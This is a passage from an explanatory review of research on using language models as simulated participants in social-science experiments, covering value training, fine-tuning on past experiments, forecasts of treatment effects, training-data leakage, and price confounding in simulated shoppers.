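The error measure was the normalised mean squared error (NMSE). The researcher rescales each predicted score *p* and each target score *t* to run from 0 to 1, squares the differences and averages them over all *n* scores:

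NMSE = [(p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)² + … + (pₙ − tₙ)²] / n

On a six-point scale, rescaling means subtracting 1 and dividing by 5. The Ohio woman's security target of 5.5 becomes 0.9. If the model's answers average 4.5, which rescales to 0.7, the squared error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A lower error is better, and its square root gives the size of a typical miss.

| Model | Value survey | Everyday scenarios | Opinion questions |
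|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, scores in prompt | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0.221 |
| LLaMA-7B, scores and definitions in prompt | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, scores and definitions in prompt | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| Trained on argument generation only | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Trained on question answering only | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Trained on both (value injection) | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

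The value survey was a 40-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The typical error on its six-point scale was about 0.9 points with value injection, compared with about 2.2 points for the same model with the longer prompt. Human judges compared arguments that the models wrote for 40 of the profiles, and the model trained on both tasks won most often against the prompted LLaMA.

The prompted models were weak baselines. The paper gives three of the target profiles in full, and answering 3.5 to every question would produce errors of about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08 on them, all far below the prompted models' average errors.

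The printed profiles also look reversed. All three score benevolence at 2.1 or lower and power at 2.8, 4.0 and 5.0, while surveys in most countries rank benevolence highest and power lowest. Skipping the score reversal that GESIS recommends produces this pattern, and Kang and colleagues do not mention reversing the scores. If they did skip this step, each model learned roughly the opposite of its group's values. The value survey could not reveal this mistake because it checks the model against the same numbers used in training.

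### Everyday scenarios and opinion questions

Kang and colleagues' second test, which they called behaviour prediction, used 500 short descriptions of everyday actions, such as making a budget so as not to go broke again. There were 50 for each value, half fitting the value and half going against it. The model had to say whether it agreed that each action was like it. The researchers compared how often it agreed with the fitting actions or disagreed with the others with the group's rescaled score for that value. The Ohio woman's achievement score of 2.5 becomes 0.3, so a model that matched it exactly would side with achievement in 15 of the 50 achievement scenarios. Nobody asked the survey's respondents about these scenarios or observed what they did, so the test shows only whether a model's agreement with descriptions is consistent with a questionnaire score.

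Even on this test, training added little. The trained model's average error was 0.071, compared with 0.073 for the untrained model with value definitions in its prompt. The improvement was statistically significant for only two of the ten values, achievement and self-direction. The prompted model had the lower error on benevolence, hedonism and tradition.

The opinion test is more informative because it uses real answers for comparison. The models answered 123 other questions from the European Social Survey, on trust, well-being, politics and democracy, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the group whose profile the model had learned. Value injection cut the average error from 0.137 to 0.099, and the improvement was significant in three of the four subjects. In the fourth, views of what democracy requires, the error rose from 0.072 to 0.140. ChatGPT did best on politics,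 but it refused to answer 30% of those questions, and the error calculation excluded the refusals.

An error of 0.099 still means a typical miss of about three points on a scale from 0 to 10. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the values. Training on the question-answering task alone did just as well, and any practice at answering on a scale might help a raw model like LLaMA-7B. The study did not include a model trained on the wrong group's profile, which would have separated the effect of the values from the effect of practice. It also didn't compare the models with the average answer across all groups, the baseline that proved hard to beat for digital twins.

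Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable differences between people come from their reactions to particular questions. This is a more fundamental reason to expect value injection to have limits, because ten general scores cannot record specific reactions such as fainting at the sight of needles.

### Later work on value-trained models

Kang and colleagues worked only with groups, because they lacked value profiles of individuals. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, repeated the training with Llama-2 7B on 154 profiles. Fourteen were artificial extremes, such as caring only about power, and 140 belonged to the real survey respondents closest to those extremes. The trained models' error on the value survey was 0.076, compared with 0.108 for prompting, a much smaller advantage than in 2023.

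As a side effect, the training also made the models more likely to produce toxic text. Choi and colleagues gave the models openings likely to lead to offensive text. The value-trained models had a 31% chance of continuing them in a toxic way, compared with 17% for the untrained model and 18% for the prompted one, even though almost none of the training arguments were toxic. Training on a profile can therefore change answers that seem unrelated to the questionnaire, which matters to a researcher who wants to simulate a whole person.

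Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models directly on questionnaire ratings instead of arguments. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten values and asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate them. For one value at a time, they trained each model to rate that value's statements 1 out of 6 and keep its other ratings the same. They also trained a control model on the same questions with no ratings changed, a kind of control that Kang and colleagues lacked.

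On statements kept out of training, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the others changed by 0.2 to 0.6. The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Nie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which verdict a person who cared less about the value would give, and two people who checked a sample found the labels mostly reasonable. On a weighted measure, verdicts shifted in the expected direction by 5 points for Falcon3 7B, 11 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 18 for Qwen3 8B.

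Conformity was the exception. All three models rated it lower after training, but their verdicts shifted slightly against the expected direction. The conformity statements were mostly about following rules and holding back, so the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, and the verdicts then shifted as expected in all three models. A change in questionnaire scores therefore does not guarantee the expected change in verdicts, and the wording of the training statements can determine whether the change carries over. The study checked only the direction of the shifts and did not compare the models' verdicts with those of people who hold these values.

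Value training also fixes the profile when the training ends, so simulating a new person requires another round of training (*Model vs. User*, 2026). Much recent work puts the values back into the prompt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned World Values Survey respondents' answers to a set of value questions into short written descriptions, then asked 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, to answer other questions as each respondent. They used a different theory of values, which places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to self-expression.

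Predictions for ten countries, averaged over many such personas, were closer to the human averages than those from demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for countries that are rare in training text, such as Ghana. Written descriptions worked better than the raw questions and answers, which suggests that the form of a persona matters as well as its content. The simulated answers still varied much less than human ones, so Abels and colleagues had to widen their spread with a statistical adjustment that keeps the average fixed. They warn that accurate national averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

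### Socrates and the SocSci210 data

Behavioural fine-tuning trains a model on participants' answers, which are closer than their values to what an experiment measures. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their dataset, SocSci210, holds 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all from an American programme that runs experiments on nationally representative samples. The researchers used an AI agent to convert the study files into a common format. It succeeded for 210 of 321 studies, so the dataset leans towards studies with tidy records.

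Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two open models from 2024, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on data from 170 studies and tested them on 40 others. They called the fine-tuned models Socrates. Each training example contains a participant's demographic facts, the text the participant read, the question and the answer. In one example, the question is how likely a 29-year-old, somewhat liberal woman would be, on a scale from 1 to 6, to recommend studying history after she reads about a student at a private university.

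They looked at two measures. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, as in the digital twin studies. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of answers. It is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the proportions who say yes, so if 30% of people and 45% of simulated participants say yes, the distance is 0.15.

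| Prediction for the 40 unseen studies | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with answers to a similar question | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Socrates (Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning) | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| A fresh resample of the human answers | – | 0.125 |

Before training, Qwen matched the human distributions no better than random answers did. Fine-tuning cut the distance between its answers and the human distributions by 26%, leaving it 13% smaller than GPT-4o's. This gap shrinks to about 6% when GPT-4o's prompt also includes a few people's answers to a similar question from another study, a method that requires no training.

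Individual accuracy fell by more than three points. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate why with ten men of the same age: five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that reproduces this distribution scores only 54% for accuracy on average, while one that always answers 1 scores 60%. Chat models without this fine-tuning tend to give such middling answers. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers was 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned LLaMA. Another method trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one that the person described gave. It raised Qwen's accuracy to 74.0% but reduced the distance much less. Researchers may therefore need different training for predicting individuals than for reproducing distributions.

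The gains were larger when the test was closer to the training data. For LLaMA3-8B, the best version cut the distance by 30% in unseen studies, by 49% for new questions within familiar studies and by 71% for new arms of familiar studies. In that last case, the predictions were closer to the recorded answers than a fresh resample of those answers would be. A simple rule, predicting that participants in a new arm will answer like those in arms already seen, might explain much of this. That rule would often be nearly right because most treatments change answers only a little, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test it.

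The bigger limitation for experiments is that neither measure captures the treatment effect. A distance of 0.151 on a yes-or-no question is a 15-point error, nearly four times the 4-point effect in the flu message trial. The error cancels out only if it is equal in both arms, and the average distance does not show whether it is. Otherwise, the predicted effect can even have the wrong sign. All of the training data also came from US samples and fixed-answer questions, so there is no evidence that Socrates would work in another country or on open-ended questions.

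### What each approach needs and how far it carries over

| Approach | Human data needed | What it has carried over to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | A few facts to a long interview per person; no training | Any question, with results that depend on how relevant the facts are | Answers too uniform, and often little better than the average |
| Value training | One questionnaire per person or group, plus thousands of labelled arguments or rated statements | New value questions reliably; opinions and moral judgments unevenly | A new round of training for each profile |
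| Behavioural fine-tuning | Thousands to millions of answers from past experiments | New arms of familiar studies best; new studies less well | Needs experiments like the one to be predicted |

A researcher with no data on the question would naturally start with prompting, and can include a value profile in the prompt. Some researchers base the prompt on a psychological theory, such as Value-Belief-Norm theory, which links people's values to their actions. Training a model separately on each value profile is harder to justify for simulating experiments, because putting a short questionnaire in the prompt of a 2026 model takes far less computation. No direct test has compared the two methods on human behaviour.

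Behavioural fine-tuning makes most sense when data from similar experiments already exist, including a trial's own pilot. Its value for new kinds of experiment is less certain. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models of different sizes on the psychology experiments behind Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices one after another. For new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model without this training. Fine-tuning also helped larger models less. Kolluri and colleagues compared Socrates only with models from 2024, so it could have a smaller lead over today's much stronger models, or none.

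## Running a simulated experiment and estimating the treatment effect

To predict a treatment effect, a researcher has to simulate the whole experiment, including the control arm. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer tested the best-known procedure for this on 70 real survey experiments. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, with prompting alone.

### The procedure

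1. The researcher draws demographic profiles that together resemble the population under study, in this case American adults.
2. Each profile goes to one arm. The prompt combines the profile with the text that real participants in that arm read, called the stimulus.
3. The model answers the study's outcome question on the study's own scale.
4. The researcher repeats this with several wordings of the prompt and averages the answers.
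5. Subtracting the control arm's average from the treated arm's average gives the predicted treatment effect.

Suppose a health authority wants to test its flu reminder in a survey before sending it out. Participants read either the reminder or nothing, then rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to get vaccinated. The authority first simulates the survey with 600 profiles, 300 per arm, and three prompt wordings. With wording 1, the model answers as the person in the profile. With wording 2, it predicts that person's answer. Wording 3 is the same as wording 2 but lists the demographic facts in a different order. All the numbers are invented.

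| Average rating | Control arm | Message arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 52 | 61 | 9 |
| Wording 2 | 47 | 52 | 5 |
| Wording 3 | 57 | 67 | 10 |
| Average of the three | 52 | 60 | 8 |
| Real survey, run later | 41 | 45 | 4 |

The simulated ratings are 11 points too high in the control arm and 15 points too high in the message arm. Subtracting the control ratings from the message ratings removes the 11 points of error common to both arms but leaves the other 4, so the estimated treatment effect is 8 points instead of 4.

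The wording alone moves the predicted effect between 5 and 10 points. A researcher who used only wording 2 would have come close to the truth by luck, and one who ran all three could have reported whichever result looked best. Averaging reduces errors that differ between wordings, but neither averaging nor adding more profiles reduces an error that all the wordings share, such as a tendency to overestimate the effect of any persuasive text.

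In a simulation, unlike in a survey of real people, the researcher can also show the same profile both versions in separate runs, so that the model has no memory of one when it responds to the other. The two arms then contain exactly the same mix of profiles, although the treatment text may still change what the model assumes about the person.

### Accuracy across 70 survey experiments

The 70 experiments in the archive were all preregistered and used nationally representative samples of Americans. Together they measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants, an average of about 1,700 people and nearly seven effects per experiment. In a survey experiment, people read or watch something and answer questions soon afterwards, so the outcome is usually an attitude or an intention.

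GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. In the published version, it also stayed high for studies not yet published or posted by the model's training cutoff, and for predictions from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

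The model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, a harder standard than a typical individual forecast because averaging many people's guesses cancels out much of the individual error. Combining the model's predictions with human ones gave better results than either alone, according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote about the paper for The Conversation. The model generally did well across demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

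The predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Researchers can shrink them, but they need human results to know by how much.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many interventions, such as twenty reminders meant to raise vaccination, on the same outcome in one large experiment. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

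### How a strong correlation can hide a wrong answer

A correlation calculated over many studies depends mostly on the large differences between them, but a health authority choosing between reminders needs to know the small differences within one study. In an invented example, a model predicts six effects from two experiments, one on arguments for a new tax and one on flu reminders.

| Experiment | Message | Real effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
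|---|---|---|---|
| Tax arguments | A | 10 | 12 |
| Tax arguments | B | 11 | 11 |
| Tax arguments | C | 12 | 10 |
| Flu reminders | D | 1 | 3 |
| Flu reminders | E | 2 | 2 |
| Flu reminders | F | 3 | 1 |

The correlation over all six effects is 0.94 because the model correctly predicts that arguments shift opinions on a new tax more than reminders shift vaccination plans. But within each experiment, it ranks the messages in exactly the wrong order, so an authority that relied on it would send reminder D, the weakest of the three.

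Correlation also does not depend on scale. Doubling all six predictions would leave the correlation at 0.94, which is why GPT-4's predictions could correlate strongly with the real effects even though they were twice as large.

Even without inflation, a correlation of 0.85 can leave large errors in a single study. After the best possible rescaling, the typical error is √(1 − 0.85²), or 0.53, times the standard deviation of the real effects across the archive. If that standard deviation is 5 points, the typical error is 2.6 points, which would not matter much for a 12-point effect but is more than half the size of a 4-point effect.

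This probably explains part of the drop in the megastudies, where the interventions share an outcome and often have similar effects. Chance error in the human data then limits how closely any forecast can match the results. If the true effects of twenty reminders have a standard deviation of 2 points and the trial measures each with a standard error of 2 points, a forecaster who knew every true effect would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with the trial's results.

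Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked two OpenAI models from June 2023 to forecast 24 effects of showing anger at work that nobody had yet published. In the underlying study, 7,665 people in 23 countries saw a man or a woman respond to a workplace incident with or without anger, then rated that person on six traits, including warmth, competence and being out of control. Each effect was the change in one trait's rating caused by anger, for one combination of the rater's gender and the rated person's gender.

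GPT-4's forecasts, averaged over 50 runs, correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But gender mattered very little, so the 24 effects differed mainly by trait. A forecaster who knew how anger changes each rating could therefore achieve a high correlation without knowing whether people judge angry women more harshly than angry men, which was the study's main question. The researchers did so while expecting much more gender bias than the study found.

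Lippert and colleagues also asked students to forecast the effects. The average forecast in one group of students captured the relative sizes of the effects better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.92, but was less accurate about their actual sizes, with a mean squared error of 0.13 compared with 0.03 for GPT-4.

### Interactions, null results and field experiments

Many experiments test whether a treatment's effect varies between people or conditions. Suppose the flu reminder raises vaccination by 6 points among people over 65 and by 2 points among younger adults. Its main effect is the average across everyone, and the interaction is the 4-point difference between the two groups. An interaction is harder to predict than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own error.

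Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. The model reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 76.0% of 618 main effects and 47.0% of 138 interactions. But only 19.4% of the simulated confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most simulated effects exceeded the original study's 95% confidence interval.

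When the original study found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced a significant one 71.6% of the time. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, so these results are not necessarily all false positives. But if a researcher simulates ten ineffective messages, most of them could well appear to work.

When a small difference between arms is significant in a simulated experiment, a likely cause is that the simulated answers vary too little. A significance test compares the difference between arms with the spread of answers inside them. With 300 people per arm, a 2-point difference on a 100-point scale is well within chance if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, as human answers might. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same difference is significant. Adding more simulated participants also makes small differences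 significant.

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as taking a job or giving to charity, often over months. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 of them published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to extract each experiment's setting and conclusions, then to write two false versions of every conclusion. For the finding that housing vouchers reduce employment, one false version said that vouchers increase employment and the other said that the two are unrelated. An OpenAI GPT model then read the setting and picked one of the three conclusions, without simulating participants.

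The model picked the correct option for 78% of 1,261 conclusions, compared with 33% for random choice. A fairer baseline may be higher, because if most published conclusions report some effect, a model that never chose "no relationship" would be guessing between two options. The test also did not cover effect size, since Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions that had stated them.

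When asked each question several times, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Its errors are mostly bias rather than variance, so running it again would rarely reveal a mistake. Accuracy was lowest for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

### Leakage and how to test for it

A model may recall a study's results instead of predicting them if its training data included a journal article, working paper or news report that described them. This leakage does not include knowledge of earlier research on the same subject, because human experts use that knowledge too.

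The usual safeguard is to test the model only on results that appeared after its training data ended, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did for part of their archive. The relevant date is when the findings first became public. Chen and colleagues used a 2024 journal date to pick out experiments that the model was less likely to have seen, but this gives only weak protection because economists often circulate working papers years before a journal publishes them.

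Training cutoffs are also imprecise. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which studies forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would reach completion, notes that training data contain little from the last months before a cutoff, so a model may have missed a result that it could have seen. The paper therefore compares models with different cutoffs. If Claude's lead over Gemini came from remembered outcomes, it should have been widest on trials that ended between April and June 2026, whose outcomes only Claude could have seen. It was narrower on those than on trials that ended after July. However, there were only 43 later trials, of which 9 stopped early, so the comparison does not show that the models remember nothing.

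Another way to check for contamination is to ask the model for the effect size directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the model's answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. This test can wrongly flag a study, because many effects in social science are small and a sensible guess may fall within that range. It can also miss contamination if the model remembers that a treatment worked but not the size of the effect.

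*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a weaker version of this check. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, where to submit papers that *Science* had already published. The model never suggested *Science* unprompted, and it chose *Science* 12% of the time from a list of four journals. This suggests that the model had not memorized where the papers appeared, but it is only indirect evidence about whether it had memorized their results.

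Telling a model to forget what it knows does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), researchers told models to ignore everything after a certain date, then compared their forecasts with those on questions whose answers the models did not know. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining gaps, even though their written reasoning showed the fewest signs of knowledge from after the date. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to detect leakage.

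If a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for the papers on two vaccination trials and found one of them. The paper recommends a stricter test for future studies, in which researchers register the model's predictions before the trial starts. Unlike a cutoff date, this also prevents researchers who already know the results from unintentionally writing prompts that lead the model towards them. Lippert and colleagues knew the 24 effects when they designed their test, and committed to a single prompt to limit the influence of that knowledge.

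### Forecasts from 2026 models

The GPT-4 results come from a model that is now more than three years old. Vivalt has tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on a related task. The models read a study's registration or analysis plan and forecast its effects directly, without simulated participants or web access. The November 2026 version of Vivalt's study covers 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

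Vivalt screened for leakage more thoroughly than most earlier work, excluding studies with any findings public before a model's test period and asking the models to report any results they recalled. The models recalled results for some of the excluded papers but none for those in the sample. Vivalt also closely examined papers with suspiciously exact forecasts and repeated the analysis without the papers that the models had forecast best.

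The table gives the average squared error, in squared standard deviations, for the 21 papers released since May 2026. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero effect for everything | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

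All the models beat both simple baselines. The largest improvement came after GPT-5.1, and the remaining differences between models were small and not always statistically significant. Forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer protocols, so part of the models' accuracy may come from what the researchers had already written in the protocols.

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its average error was 0.098. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 30% base rate, such as vaccination, one standard deviation is about 46 percentage points, so these errors are about 2.4 and 4.5 points. With a typical forecast, a researcher could therefore distinguish a reminder that raises vaccination by 4 points from one that raises it by 12, but often not from one that has no effect. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the real results.

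The newest models also exaggerated much less. For Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a forecast one point higher went with a reported effect 0.86 to 0.90 points higher, whereas GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice the real ones. But the newest models forecast the effect directly, while GPT-4 simulated participants. It is therefore unclear whether newer models would also exaggerate less as simulated participants, or whether asking for the effect directly gives estimates closer to the real size.

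### Choosing interventions, planning trials and misuse

Ashokkumar and colleagues asked 460 social scientists how they were likely to use language models' predictions of treatment effects and what risks they saw. The researchers also used their own archives of experiments to assess several uses, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and finding published effects that need replication.

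A health authority with thirty draft reminders and money to test only five can use a model that exaggerates effects, as long as it ranks messages well within one study. The megastudies are better evidence of that ability than the pooled archive.

If a model overestimates a treatment effect, a trial sized from its prediction will be too small. A trial needs about 2,100 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vaccination from 30% to 34%. If the model predicts an 8-point rise instead, the same calculation gives about 550 per arm. A trial of that size would detect the real 4-point effect only about 30% of the time, and a health authority might wrongly conclude that its reminder doesn't work.

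The forecasts can also help people make their own. In a second experiment by Lippert and colleagues, students revised their forecasts of the 24 effects after using a GPT-4 chatbot or searching the internet. The median squared error fell significantly in the chatbot group, from 0.27 to 0.23, but the drop from 0.30 to 0.28 in the internet group was not statistically significant. The two improvements did not differ enough to show that the chatbot helped more than searching.

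Someone who wants to discourage vaccination could use the same ranking ability. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such posts and still help a user find the most damaging ones in an existing collection. Bickley argues that safeguards therefore need to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing.

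This work may be difficult to repeat later because companies can change or retire proprietary models without notice. A model used to forecast a planned trial may be retired before the trial ends. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

### Piloting the questionnaire

Simulated participants can also help before there is any effect to predict, by showing where a questionnaire is unclear. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this that does not require the simulated answers to be accurate. A researcher submits a draft study, and the tool creates 50 varied personas, runs the study on them with an open model and collects the reasoning the model writes before each answer. It then searches this reasoning for signs that personas read the same question differently.

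One draft survey asked how often people had encountered online content created or substantially modified with AI. Some simulated participants answered "rarely", reasoning that they knew little about AI and would probably not recognise such content. Others answered "often" because they considered themselves good at spotting it. The question mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they notice. The suggested revision asks how often people came across content they believed AI had created or modified.

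The answers alone might not have shown this problem. In another survey, on trust in scientists, a scientist might think of scientists as a group they belong to while someone else thinks of them as a political institution, and both might tick the same box. Pilot studies with people also reveal such problems, but these studies are small and often recruit people similar to the research team.

Hazra and colleagues compared the tool with human pilots and with a model that criticised the design without simulating anyone. The simulations produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than either, and cost about the same as the human pilots or less. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems that they had otherwise found only through human pilots or further interviews. These results support the quality of the criticisms but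 don't show that the revised questionnaires produced better data.

The model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This matters less when checking a question for ambiguity than when forecasting, because a question that can be read in several ways needs rewriting wherever those readings came from. It makes sense to check for ambiguity before forecasting, since a simulation that uses a question people misread will at best predict their answers to the misread question.

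## When the treatment text changes the simulated person

Changing the treatment text in a simulated experiment can also change the simulated person. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), whose examples include a healthcare provider studying barriers to care, presents simulated users as a way to hold a person's background fixed while one thing changes. But a profile fixes only the facts it states, even when both arms contain the same profiles. The model fills in the rest after reading the treatment text, so the unstated details can differ between arms.

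### Why random assignment is not enough

In a real trial, participants have an income, a medical history and habits before anyone assigns them to an arm. Random assignment balances these between the arms, apart from chance, even if nobody measures them. Statisticians call such a comparison unconfounded, meaning that the treatment is the only systematic difference between the arms that could affect the outcome.

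If a prompt describes a simulated participant only as "a 45-year-old man", his income is unspecified until the model produces text that depends on it. The model then supplies an income that fits the whole prompt, including the treatment. Random assignment can balance age and other facts stated in the profiles, but it cannot balance traits that the model supplies later.

### Demand that rose with the price

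In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) used grocery prices to demonstrate the problem. They chose 40 products and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. For every product and price, they asked the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini 50 times whether a customer who saw the product at that price would buy it. They also ran the study with 991 Americans from a representative panel.

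Real people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, so their demand curve was an upside-down U. The curve kept this shape even without the zero price, which might be an unusual input for a model.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in other details of the scene at each price. At higher prices, the model also gave a higher price for a rival product, a higher price at the customer's last purchase and a later expiry date. These are sensible guesses about a real shop, where a very cheap yogurt may be about to expire. In an experiment, however, the researcher sets the price at random, so the other details should not vary with it.

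The size of the resulting error follows from a simple equation. Let *D* be the price, *Y* the chance of buying and *U* the combined influence of everything else, so that Y = βD + U. The researcher wants β, the effect of the price alone. Comparing prices in the simulation gives

estimated effect = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

The last term is the average increase in *U* per extra dollar. In a randomized experiment on people, it is zero apart from chance. Suppose an extra dollar lowers the chance of buying by 6 points. If the model also assumes that competitors charge more and the food is fresher, and these assumptions add 4 points, the simulated effect is −2 points. If they add 8 points, the effect is +2, and the simulated customers seem to prefer higher prices.

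Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. A prompt that gives a price of $5 could mean that a shop happens to charge $5 or that an experimenter set the price to $5. In causal inference, the distribution of customers' responses is written P(Y | D) in the first case and P(Y | do(D)) in the second. These distributions differ, so no model can simulate both correctly from the same prompt. Gui and Toubia think models simulating an experiment are likely to wrongly take the first reading because they learn mostly from text about ordinary life, where nobody randomizes prices. Their proof does not show that models must do so.

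### Adding detail or revealing the design

Analysts of real-world data often adjust for other variables to deal with confounding, and a researcher can imitate this by writing those variables into the prompt. Adding demographic facts improved the simulated demand curve but did not fix it. Gui and Toubia then also stated the price of a drink competing with a pack of Coca-Cola, setting it at Coca-Cola's regular price of $8.26. The simulated customers now always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than its rival and never when it cost more, though real shoppers are less attentive to such differences. Adjusting real data cannot affect choices people have already made, but a model can give too much weight to a fact in its prompt, a distortion that consumer researchers call focalism.

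More detail can therefore make predictions worse. Gui and Toubia tested this on the Twin-2K-500 participants, who had answered the same pricing questions. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding ten more facts, such as attitudes to risk and the environment, raised it back to about 20. Gui and Toubia added the facts in only one order, so it is unclear whether the number of facts or their subject raised the error.

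Their preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, which they call unblinding. The prompt gives the range from which the survey randomly draws the price and explains that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53 points to 40, which is still very large. Fine-tuning on human answers to the pricing survey helped far more. It cut the error on unfamiliar types of product to 13 points without unblinding and 11 with it.

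The test changed the model's role as well as the information it had about the design. The original prompt told the model to be a customer, while the unblinded one told it to be an expert who predicts customer behavior, so some of the gain may come from the new role. Unblinding also removes a safeguard, since blinding is meant to stop participants from acting on guesses about what the researcher expects. A model told that price is the treatment may reproduce the textbook rule that demand falls as prices rise.

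Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the pricing task with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025. With every model, the ordinary prompt failed and adding a description of the experiment's design fixed the curve. GPT-4o's written reasoning treated a price of zero as a mistake under the ordinary prompt, but as a free product when the prompt described the design.

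Describing the design to the model was not always enough to reproduce human results when participants had to work out what others knew. In one crowdfunding game with human participants, good inventions attracted funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer a refund bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result with or without the description. It matched the human result only when the prompt also told it to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare expected values. Such an instruction builds the study's theory into the simulation, so the simulation cannot test that theory. Kong and colleagues accept that researchers running a new experiment would need to draw such guidance from pilot studies or theory and refine it over time.

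### Whether people have the same problem

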